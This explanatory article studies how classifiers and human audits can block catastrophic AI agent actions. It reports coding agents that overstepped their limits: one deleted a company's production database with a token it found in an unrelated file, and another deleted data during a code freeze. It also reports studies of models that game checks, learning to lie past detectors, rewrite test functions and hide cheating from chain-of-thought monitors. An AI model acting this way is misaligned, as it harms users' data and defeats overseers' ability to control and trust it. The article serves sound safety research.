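# Blocking catastrophic AI actions with learned classifiers and limited human audits

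## Why block actions at all, if an AI system can learn from its mistakes?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that can run commands, edit files and send requests to other computers as well as answer questions. Some of these actions can't be undone. One way to limit the danger is to require approval before each action takes effect. The approval can come from a person, a classifier (a model that has learned to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones), or both.

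On April 24, 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software, was one request away from deleting the live production database that the company's customers depended on. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it hit a credential problem. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

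A single command deleted the database in nine seconds, and nothing blocked it. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token was valid and gave access to the whole account. Railway's API also carried out deletions immediately, while the same deletion made in the dashboard would have been delayed by 48 hours. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that rental firms lost reservations and that some could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

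### Catastrophic actions and the two ways to misjudge them

That command was a *proposed action* just before the agent sent it. It was also a *catastrophic action* if the agent's overseers considered it so harmful or irreversible that they would not accept it even once. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for actions that a human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. Its example is a learning car, which may drive too slowly for a while but must never hit a pedestrian. A *blocker* is anything that can stop a proposed action before it runs.

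If the blocker is a *catastrophe classifier*, it gives each proposed action a score for how likely it is to be catastrophic, and it blocks the action when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the deletion of an unidentified storage volume gets 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 lets the deletion through. A threshold of 0.1 stops it, along with a good deal of harmless tidying-up that happens to score 0.15. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

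| | The blocker stops it | The blocker lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic action** | Correct block | Miss: the harm happens |
| **Acceptable action** | False block: the agent loses time or fails at its task | Correct pass |

The *miss rate*, β, is the share of catastrophic actions that the blocker lets through. The *false-block rate*, α, is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a classifier for Anthropic's coding agent, uses the usual statistical names, false-negative rate and false-positive rate. A miss does far more harm than a false block. In Anthropic's system, a false block typically makes the agent retry once, after which it finds another route.

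The harm that a given miss rate β allows also depends on the *base rate* p, the share of the agent's proposals that are catastrophic. Multiplying the two rates gives the *escape rate*, q = pβ, which is the chance that a given proposal is catastrophic and gets through.

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane believed that the backups had gone too, and began rebuilding customers' records from payments, calendars and email. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable, but Railway held separate disaster copies off site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. Railway then extended its 48-hour delay to every deletion, including those that programs request. If the same agent sent the same command now, someone could reverse it the next morning. Whether an action is catastrophic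 therefore depends as much on the system that receives it as on the action itself, and making more actions reversible is an easy way to reduce the number of catastrophic ones.

Some mistakes are irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm from 0, for a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7. The example at 10 is leaking a company's entire source code, where a grace period doesn't help because nobody can take back code that strangers have copied.

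### When correction after the fact is enough

Blocking recoverable errors is often a waste of effort. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files inside a project without running the classifier, since version control keeps the earlier text and a programmer can review the change later. If the agent writes a bad function, someone loses an hour and reverts it, but developers can train the next version on the example.

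The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this idea precise in 2021 by defining the *low-stakes setting*, in which no small number of decisions matters much and only average behaviour counts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restates his target. Let D be the largest loss of utility any one decision can cause, k the delay before retraining (counted in decisions), and T the *horizon*, the total number of decisions. A system that keeps retraining on a perfect objective should achieve a total utility within O(Dk√T) of what an aligned model (one that does what its overseers want) would have achieved. The O means "up to a constant factor".

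The derivation considers each decision separately. It compares the future in which the system makes its own choice at step t with the future in which an aligned model makes that choice, assuming that an aligned model makes every later decision in both. The difference is the shortfall from that one choice, and it is at most D. Adding these shortfalls over all T steps gives the total, because each choice starts from the state the previous one left. If the system learns from these shortfalls by gradient descent (many small corrections, each in the direction that reduces the loss) and the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), a standard result in online learning limits their sum to the order of D√T. Late retraining introduces the factor k. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the bound is plausible for them but not proven.

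The target is attractive because the average shortfall per decision shrinks as Dk/√T as the number of decisions T grows. The argument also covers *distribution shift*, a change in the kind of situations the system meets that makes its past error rates unreliable. The system does badly for a while, then retrains on the new cases and recovers. If each decision has low stakes, this temporary drop in performance does little harm.

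This guarantee is useful only if D, the most that a single decision can lose, is small. Suppose that everything at stake is worth 1,000,000 units, that the system takes 10,000 decisions, that retraining lags by 10 decisions, and that the hidden constant is 1. Then k√T is 10 × 100 = 1,000. If the worst decision loses 1 unit, the shortfall is at most 1,000 units, or 0.1% of the total, which is a useful guarantee. If the worst decision loses 1,000 units, a thousandth of what is at stake, the bound equals the full 1,000,000 units and the guarantee is already empty. If one decision can destroy everything, the bound is a billion units, a thousand times more than there is to lose, and a system that destroyed everything with its first action would still satisfy it.

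A longer horizon does not make the learning guarantee useful when one action can end the business. With ordinary errors, the value at stake over T decisions grows in proportion to T and the shortfall only with √T, so the shortfall becomes a smaller share of the total. But an action that ends the business also forfeits the value of every later decision. If each decision is worth v, the largest loss from one mistake, D, is roughly vT. The bound on the shortfall, kD√T, where k is a constant, then becomes vkT√T, which exceeds the total value, vT, whenever T is greater than 1.

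Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, add a second difficulty. Their proposal trains a research agent through debates between AI systems, and they expect the trained agent to still make mistakes in a small share ε′ of cases. The bound becomes O(Dk√T + Dε′T), and the new term grows in proportion to T, so its average over T never shrinks. They respond by keeping D small through engineering. The agent works in an offline data centre that its developers reset after a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours. The safety argument holds only if serious sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can take between resets.

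They concede that the argument fails in high-stakes settings for two reasons. First, a few errors are by definition enough to do unacceptable damage. Second, retraining cannot be relied on to hold the error rate steady, because it may come after the damage. They suggest, among other things, checking candidate actions before the agent carries them out. They expect this to help with the second problem but only partly solve the first.

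### When a single mistake is a failure

Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent learning by trial and error, with no prior knowledge, will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Even then, it may not keep avoiding it. In their Atari experiments, agents that were heavily penalized for catastrophes but not blocked never stopped causing them. An accident at one company also does not necessarily prevent a similar one at another. Nine months before the PocketOS deletion, Fortune (2025) reported that a different coding agent, made by Replit, had deleted another live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes.

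Christiano had modelled this harder case well before he defined the low-stakes one. He wrote the essay in May 2016 and later reposted it on the forum LessWrong under his username, as paulfchristiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2019). An agent acts over a series of episodes, and each episode yields a transcript of everything the agent observed and did, together with a reward between 0 and 1. There is also a reviewer, the "oracle", who can look at any transcript and judge whether it is catastrophic. During training the learner may consult the reviewer freely, even about invented transcripts, so the lessons can begin before the agent has touched the real world. While the agent is acting it may not ask, because there is no time to wait for an answer. (At PocketOS there were nine seconds.)

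A single catastrophic transcript from the real world means immediate failure. Christiano therefore judges a learning method separately on the probability of a catastrophe and on the total reward if none occurs, because a single average would let a large enough reward offset a catastrophe. The system's operators must choose a *risk tolerance*, δ, which is the highest probability they will accept of any catastrophe over the whole horizon. The learner's reward only has to match that of the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, so the learner may give up any extra reward a reckless policy could have gained.

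If reviewers could answer unlimited questions, developers could run the agent in every possible environment before each episode, show a reviewer the results, add each catastrophic transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until no more catastrophes turned up. Christiano notes that a competent learner will reach that point, but the number of environments to search is exponentially large. His practical substitute is adversarial training, in which a second system searches for situations that make the agent fail. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, who has worked on adversarial training, argued for it on the grounds that a very intelligent system with almost any influence on the world could do irrecoverable damage in a few actions, so it has to be right every time or nearly every time.

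The model also requires a reviewer whose verdicts make sense. Christiano assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the world does. In the comments under his post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah called this a strong assumption. If the reviewer judges only outcomes and the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, then any outcome the reviewer would call catastrophic is produced by some environment regardless of what the agent does, so no policy is safe. Avoiding this requires either restricting what the environment can do or having the reviewer judge the agent's actions too. Shah suspected that the second option comes down to asking whether the actions were *knowably* going to cause something bad. In that case the method guards only against foreseeable catastrophes, which is less than Christiano promised in the post.

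Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that the post already covers this. The reviewer sees actions as well as observations, and should mark a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation it could fairly have been expected to handle. An agent required to prevent every catastrophe, rmoehn added, would spend its effort on foreseeing disasters and neglect its task. Shah accepted allowing some slack, but objected that the reviewer must somehow decide when an agent is to blame. He thought the post should have said that the whole scheme depends on this, and rmoehn agreed.

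Shah's argument seems stronger, and it applies directly to blockers. The PocketOS command identified the storage volume by a string of letters and digits. With only that string to identify the volume, a judge could foresee a deletion but could not know that a business depended on the data. The judge can either look up what the volume holds or block every irreversible deletion whose target is unclear and accept the false blocks. Christiano adds that a human judge is enough only for weak systems, because a powerful one might take catastrophic actions that look harmless. For powerful systems, he wants people and AI to judge together, as a team more competent than the system under review.

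Because the agent is not allowed to ask questions in mid-action, a third commenter, avturchin, proposed training a separate model to predict the reviewer's verdicts. The agent could consult that model when there is no time to consult the reviewer. A catastrophe classifier does something similar.

### In training and in deployment, before the action and after

A blocker can operate at two stages. Saunders and colleagues block actions during *training*. A person watches the agent learn and replaces each catastrophic action with a safe one, until a classifier trained on those interventions takes over. This is meant to let the agent explore without causing even one catastrophe. But the agent keeps changing as it learns, so the actions it proposes later may differ from those the classifier was trained on.

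Anthropic's classifier works in deployment, where the agent is already competent and is working on systems that people care about. Distribution shift there comes from new users, unfamiliar software and the next model release. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: too much initiative, an honest mistake about what an action will affect, hidden instructions planted by an attacker, and goals of its own. Anthropic's remedy in all four cases is to block the action, so the classifier doesn't need to determine why the agent attempted it.

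People contribute to both arrangements through *audits*, in which a person judges a single action. An audit before the action runs can stop it. A later audit can't save the database, but it can show how often the blocker fails, provided that auditors check actions the blocker let through as well as those it stopped. The same judgement can both stop an action and help measure the blocker. Anthropic measured its classifier on 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped, including some actions that an employee had refused to approve and others found only in later review. In every case a person had to read what the agent was doing and judge it, and the number of times people can do that in a given period is the *audit budget*, B.

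## How can a classifier take over from a human blocker during training?

If the catastrophe is simple enough, a person can watch an agent for a few hours and block its catastrophic actions. This produces enough labelled examples to train a classifier that does all later blocking. Saunders and colleagues introduced this approach in 2017 as human-intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward.

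### From a person's labels to a classifier

At every step, the person sees the environment's state and the agent's proposed action. An acceptable action goes through. If the action is catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent gets a penalty in place of its reward. The agent can therefore learn from an attempted catastrophe without causing it. The system stores each state and proposed action, labeled by whether the person blocked the action.

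Saunders and colleagues then train a neural network to predict those labels. Their agents played Atari video games, so the network took a screen image and the proposed action as input and produced a score between 0 and 1. Standard training penalizes misses no more heavily than false blocks, so the researchers addressed misses afterwards by adjusting the blocking threshold. They suggest starting with a threshold so low that the classifier also blocks many harmless actions, and raising it only until the agent can learn its task. This procedure does not guarantee that the classifier will catch every catastrophic action.

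The person keeps watching until the classifier does well on labelled examples that it did not train on. In the Atari experiments this took about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed to human speed. The researchers then paused the game, trained the network and let the agent play at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours, with the classifier replacing the person for all of that time. The classifier blocked actions and chose a safe substitute for each one, imitating the person's choices.

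The scheme needs an environment that can be delayed while a person decides, which rules out inherently fast tasks. Computer tasks can usually be delayed, though Saunders and colleagues warn that slowing them down could make the agent's learning too slow to be practical.

### Three games

Deaths in Atari games do no real harm, so the researchers chose certain events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means running away from the Coyote. Agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

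With HIRL, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused no catastrophes, and both played well. The Pong classifier also stopped every catastrophe with agents it had not trained on, including agents with a different learning algorithm and one that earlier training had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Developers who test many agents in one environment might therefore need to collect the human labels only once.

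HIRL was less successful in Road Runner, where it cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but did not eliminate them. This figure is an escape rate, so it depends on how often the agent attempts catastrophic actions as well as how often the classifier misses them.

Preventing deaths was difficult partly because the agent could score more by dying. If it loses a life at exactly the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it scores more points than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual form of this trick, and deaths stayed rare for most of the run. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had found a new version of the trick, in which it moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for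 the Coyote to kill it.

The researchers presume that the classifier failed on this position because it looks different from the rest of the game. The classifier had learned from 20,000 frames, and by the time it failed the agent had played 800 times as many. The researchers also found mistakes in the labels when they went back through the 20,000 frames. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and trained the classifier again, and deaths fell by a factor of 20, from an average of 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The classifier had therefore learned some of the person's mistakes, and correcting them may have improved safety more than many extra hours of watching would have.

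### Why the classifier has to stay

The agent receives a penalty for every blocked attempt, so it might learn to stop trying, which would make the classifier unnecessary. Saunders and colleagues tested this with a baseline agent that had no classifier. As in HIRL, a person blocked its catastrophic actions at first, but after that the actions took effect and brought a large negative reward. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in a whole episode (one play of the game), so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm capped rewards and penalties at 1, so the penalty could not be that large.

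These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate did not seem to be falling to zero in any of the games. For Pong, the researchers traced the cause to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new material. (The name has nothing to do with catastrophic actions.) An agent that has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen stops having experiences there. Further training gradually alters the parts of the network that kept it away, until it goes back and incurs the penalty again. The baseline agent causes a real catastrophe each time it relearns to stay away.

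The evidence comes from the HIRL agent in Pong. After long training, the researchers could safely count how often the agent attempted a catastrophe because the classifier was still blocking it. They tested the agent with learning on and off, and had it either sample actions from its own probabilities or always take the action it rated highest.

| Is the agent still learning? | How it picks actions | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
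|---|---|---|
| Yes | At random, by its probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Yes | Always the top-rated action | 0.079 (0.017) |
| No | At random, by its probabilities | 0.003 (0.001) |
| No | Always the top-rated action | 0 (0) |

An agent that was still learning but acted without randomness made more catastrophic attempts, about one in every 13 episodes, so randomness was not their main cause. Switching off learning reduced the attempts. Even after the ordinary agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. A test in which an agent attempts no catastrophes is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave some updates later.

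Developers could freeze the agent and remove the blocker when training ends. The last row of the table gives some support for this in Pong, where a frozen agent keeps meeting the situations it trained on. It gives much less support for this with a coding agent, because the agent meets new users and unfamiliar software every day and its developers will probably want to train it further.

### What the labels cost

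Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a short formula. If a person needs t seconds to judge one observation and the training set holds N observations, the total time is C = t × N. Most of those observations are harmless, and the classifier also needs a reasonable number of catastrophic ones. Call that number N_cat, and let ρ be the number of observations a person sees for each catastrophic one. Then N = ρ × N_cat, and

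C = t × ρ × N_cat

In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds on average to judge an observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the classifier needed 120 catastrophic examples. That gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of human labelling.

The human labour was low because an untrained agent often enters the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames, this agent had mostly learned to stay out, and ρ had risen to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, perhaps because it had trained on a similar game, the labour would have been 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of continuous watching to teach a network that a paddle should keep away from the bottom of the screen. Even at a tenth of a second per judgement, which the researchers treat as the human limit, the work would take two weeks.

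Since ρ = 1/p, where p is the base rate, the formula becomes C = t × N_cat / p. **A safer agent's blocker therefore takes more human labour to train**, and halving the base rate doubles the labour. This is a problem because people most want to deploy agents that rarely attempt anything catastrophic. Suppose a coding agent proposes one catastrophic action in a million, and a reviewer needs ten seconds per action. Collecting 120 examples by watching the agent would take 1.2 billion seconds, or 38 years.

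Training the classifier on an early, unskilled version of the agent takes less human labor, and the Atari experiments did this. But a skilled agent makes different mistakes and reaches places the early one never did. In all three games, the catastrophes could happen right at the start. In another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, however, the agent can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms, and Saunders and colleagues note that the algorithms of 2017 might take 100 million frames to reach them all. They estimate that watching those frames would take a year or more of a person's time, and conclude that their version of HIRL would not scale even to other Atari games.

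Several of the proposed remedies each target one factor of the formula. A classifier that learns from fewer examples lowers N_cat, and people might help by recording what made an action catastrophic instead of only marking it as blocked. An agent that seeks out catastrophes early in training lowers ρ, although the person has to stop every extra attempt in time. A faster-learning agent could help or hurt. It covers the environment sooner, so the person has less to watch, but it also soon stops making the mistakes that the classifier needs to learn from.

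The person could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar parts of the environment. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the person might return only when the agent is about to enter a new room. The system that calls the person back must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe, a requirement that already applies to the classifier in HIRL.

### Catching harm before the last moment

Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that they call "locally avoidable", meaning that a different action just beforehand is enough to avert them. The overseer only has to notice that something bad is about to happen and needs no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong may not be locally avoidable, because the decisive error can come hundreds of frames earlier, and by the end no move can save the point. Similarly, a software agent that switches off a company's backups destroys nothing, so a blocker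 that judges one action at a time could reasonably allow it. But if data is deleted the following week, it can no longer be restored from a backup.

A *world model*, a network that predicts which state will follow a given action, might help with this. It would let a system try out actions in prediction before taking them. Saunders and colleagues saw this as a way to learn that an action is catastrophic without anyone ever taking it, much as chemists know to avoid some substances that no one has ever been exposed to.

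One successor, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), used the idea to try to reduce the amount of human-labelled experience the classifier needs. A planner with a learned world model explores the environment, supervised by a person or a blocker, and the classifier is trained on the planner's experience.

*Look Before You Leap* (2021) uses the world model to decide which actions to block. At each step, the system predicts the next several steps under the agent's current policy, and a classifier checks the whole imagined sequence. If the sequence leads to a catastrophe, the system can reject the first action while there are still other options. The classifier is an ensemble of networks trained separately on the same task, so disagreement between them signals that the prediction is uncertain. To counter forgetting, the method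 stores safe and unsafe experiences separately so that the many safe ones don't crowd out the few unsafe ones. It also eases the labelling problem somewhat, because the classifier can learn from existing logs or explicit safety rules as well as from live interventions.

How much this helps depends on how far ahead the predictions stay accurate. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right and one wrong step spoils the rest, a ten-step forecast is right about 90% of the time and a hundred-step forecast only about 37%. Predicting a few steps ahead would be enough to notice a paddle drifting towards the bottom of the screen, but not to spot an error hundreds of frames before a lost point, or to connect this week's change to the backups with next week's deletion.

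Earlier methods in robotics mostly left a human operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learned agent decides when to step in, chooses the corrective action and returns control. This overseer keeps learning alongside the first agent, so it has a better chance of keeping up with changes in that agent than HIRL's classifier, which stayed fixed after it took over. A person can still take over as a backstop.

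### What happens when an agent trains against its blocker

The Road Runner agent trained for millions of frames against a fixed classifier, and only the deaths that the classifier missed could raise its score. Any training process that rewards results tends to find such gaps. Researchers have since studied the same situation in language models, using detectors for lying and cheating instead of a catastrophe classifier.

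Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, varied the detector's miss rate. In their tasks, a user asks a model about facts it has been given. In one, an app has shown unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The training scheme scores an undetected lie at 2, a true answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. A model trained against a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in 8% of its answers. When the detector caught only 57%, the model lied in 93% of its answers. The change was abrupt, with more than 85% of answers deceptive once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies.

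If the detector misses a share β of lies at random, a lie earns 2β − (1 − β) = 3β − 1 points on average, which exceeds the 1 point for honesty only when β is above two thirds. The models turned to lying when β was only about a quarter, which is worrying because they must have learned which lies the detector misses. The detector's scores fit this explanation. Nearly all of the deceptive model's answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above typical true answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms.

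The training method also mattered. The abrupt change appeared when the model generated its own answers and received a score for each, which is also how a HIRL agent learns. When the model instead learned from a fixed set of example answers, a detector that caught 82% of lies left only 15% of answers deceptive. Keeping the model close to an honest starting version also helped, especially with a weaker detector. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, but that figure depends on their data and reward values. It would be a mistake to apply it to catastrophic actions, where a 10% miss rate could be disastrous even if the agent doesn't learn to evade the detector.

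A monitor's accuracy before training is a weak guide to how well it will work during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems that it could cheat on by rewriting the function that runs the tests. They penalised this cheating whenever a monitor flagged it. The monitor was either a larger language model that judged the answer or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The model still learned to cheat in most runs.

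Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that gave the correct verdict except in a random 10% or 30% of cases. These suppressed cheating as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The model couldn't learn to exploit random errors, and with the 90% accurate version, cheating earned 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. A real monitor's errors follow a pattern, which the model learned to exploit. When the monitor was a language-model judge, the share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share with printed, labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. The Coyote's corner in Road Runner was a similar weakness.

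A second monitor offers limited protection, because training against one monitor can weaken others too. On the first three runs against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Wong and colleagues caution that this may reflect weak judges or weak prompts. If the result holds more widely, developers cannot treat two similar classifiers as independent checks.

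Light penalties did not stop the cheating, while heavy ones suppressed it better but put more pressure on the model to evade the monitor. In the most severe setup, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. The researchers also tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. This had no benefit when the monitors were judges. When they were probes, it stopped the model from shifting its internal activity to avoid detection, though the model could still cheat in ways the probes had missed from the start.

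Better design did help on a second task, in which the model wrote short biographies and could score well by inventing facts. A stronger judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier problems, stopped the inventions completely. A probe did little on the same task. It caught 68% of the bad answers in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned. All these results come from one small model that did not write out its reasoning, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

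Many current models write out their reasoning, which gives a detector more evidence. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) explored using this text to catch cheating on coding tasks. In a discussion of that work, thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* reports that when developers also trained the models against what they found in the reasoning, enough of this pressure led the models to hide their intent there while continuing to cheat.

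*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model of that name, describes a similar case in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. This comparison is good evidence that the pressure made the model mention its cheating less often, but it does not establish that the pressure caused the increase in cheating, which might have happened anyway.

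The Google result only partly carries over to blocking actions. A model can leave a word out of its reasoning and still do the same thing, but an agent can't delete a database without sending a command that deletes it. The result therefore applies most directly to blockers that rely on the agent's stated reasons. Training an agent on the verdicts of a blocker that ignores its reasoning may still change that reasoning, though. In toy experiments, the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model for mentioning a certain form of cheating in its final output also removed the mention from its reasoning. Developers who train an agent on a blocker's verdicts may therefore lose some of the evidence that would help a person audit the agent.

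An agent also needs something to gain from evading the classifier. The experiments with language models all rewarded lying or cheating. In Pong, entering the forbidden zone earned nothing, and the classifier kept working. Most catastrophic actions by a coding agent would probably go unrewarded too, since deleting a customer's data doesn't usually help to finish the job. But some would be rewarded, as in Road Runner. The agent at PocketOS deleted the storage volume to get past a credential problem, and training that rewards finished tasks would reward a shortcut like that whenever it worked and the blocker missed it.

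HIRL's penalty for blocked actions reminds the agent what to avoid. If the classifier blocked actions without penalising the agent, the agent would probably attempt more catastrophes and depend more on the classifier to stop them. Cundy and Gleave suggest keeping a separate monitor out of training and using it to check whether the model has adapted to the first one. Audits of actions that the classifier let through could serve the same purpose. The Road Runner researchers could more easily tell that their classifier had failed, because they could see the deaths accumulate and then watch the videos.

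## Why does the miss rate decide how safe the system is?

An operator who won't accept a single catastrophe can't wait for failures to accumulate, as researchers could with Road Runner. The operator must estimate in advance the probability that at least one catastrophic action will get through over the whole horizon. That probability depends on the base rate, the miss rate and the number of actions, and only indirectly on the false-block rate.

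### From one action to a million

With base rate p and miss rate β, a proposed action causes a catastrophe with probability pβ, the escape rate, and causes none with probability 1 − pβ. Suppose that every action carries the same risk and that what happens at one step makes a catastrophe at the next no more and no less likely. Under this independence assumption, the chance that all T actions are safe is 1 − pβ multiplied by itself T times, so

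P(at least one catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − pβ)^T ≈ 1 − exp(−pβT)

The approximation is close whenever pβ is small. The product pβT is the expected number of escapes.

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the actions an agent proposes is catastrophic. In a million actions, it would make ten catastrophic proposals on average. This base rate is invented, though the trained Pong agent of Saunders and colleagues kept attempting catastrophes at about the same rate per frame. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 actions by agents running on its models and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. Most irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are not catastrophic. At the invented rate, about one in 800 irreversible actions would be catastrophic.

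The first two miss rates in the table come from Anthropic's tests of its deployed classifier, and the other two are targets.

| Miss rate β | Expected escapes | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.7 | 82% |
| 6.6% | 0.66 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1% |

Early reductions in the miss rate lower the chance of a catastrophe less than they seem to. Cutting the miss rate from 17% to 6.6% removes three fifths of the expected escapes but still leaves roughly even odds of a catastrophe. Once the expected number of escapes is well below one, the chance of a catastrophe falls in proportion to the miss rate.

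### The requirement on each action

Operators can also start from a risk tolerance δ and work backwards to the escape rate they can accept. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Over T actions with escape rate q, the chance of a catastrophe is therefore at most Tq, and it stays within the tolerance if

q ≤ δ/T

This rule is safe even when the actions are not independent. If they are independent, the exact limit is 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T), which is only half a percent looser for a tolerance of 1%.

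Since q = pβ, the miss rate can be at most δ/(pT), which is the risk tolerance divided by the expected number of catastrophic proposals. With a tolerance of 1% and ten expected proposals, the limit is 0.1%. A company that runs a hundred of these agents and wants to keep their combined risk within 1% needs a miss rate of at most 0.001%, or one miss per 100,000 catastrophic proposals.

### Why accuracy is misleading

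Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that the blocker gets right, is almost useless for checking this requirement. In the example, a blocker that allows everything lets through all ten catastrophes but is 99.999% accurate, because it is wrong only ten times in a million. Anthropic's full classifier, with its 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-block rate, would be less accurate, at 99.6%, because it would make about 4,000 mistakes, 400 times as many as the blocker that allows everything.

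A classifier trained to minimise overall error will mostly learn to avoid false blocks, because the overall error rate is pβ + (1 − p)α, where p is the fraction of actions that are catastrophic, β is the miss rate and α is the false-block rate. Here p is 0.00001, so the miss rate has a weight of only 0.00001 and the false-block rate has a weight of 0.99999.

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) describes the same problem in data from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities worldwide. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations came before the start of a state-led mass killing. A model that never predicts a mass killing would be right 99% of the time.

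The 4,000 false blocks in the example waste time but don't directly make a catastrophe more likely. They could do so indirectly if people who are interrupted too often stop using the blocker. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, responded to frequent approval requests by switching to a mode with no restrictions, and that a sizable minority wrote rules that allowed any command beginning with "python".

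Even a very good blocker can make the system much less safe than its miss rate suggests if users bypass it for a small share of the agent's work. Suppose the blocker misses 0.1% of catastrophic actions, but users send 1% of the agent's work around it, where nothing stops a catastrophic action. If catastrophic actions are as common in that work as elsewhere, the miss rate for the whole system is 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%. The chance of a catastrophe in the example rises from 1% to about 10%.

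### Setting the threshold

Avoiding a few misses can require many false blocks, as Anthropic's classifier shows. Its first stage is a fast filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. It misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and falsely blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. A second stage rechecks the actions the filter flagged. It releases most of the harmless ones, cutting false blocks to 0.4%, but it also releases some dangerous ones, raising misses to 17%. In the example, using the filter alone would prevent about one more catastrophe but cause 81,000 more false blocks. The blocker would stop the agent at about every twelfth action instead of every 250th.

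One way to choose a threshold is to weigh the harm of a miss against the harm of a false block. If s is the probability that an action is catastrophic, blocking it is worthwhile when s times the harm of a miss exceeds (1 − s) times the harm of a false block. If a miss is a million times as harmful as a false block, the blocker should stop anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, notes that this approach requires someone to know how harmful each error is and sets no explicit limit on the rate of the more serious error. The approach also needs scores that are accurate at probabilities as low as one in a million, and a classifier trained on a few hundred examples is unlikely to produce them.

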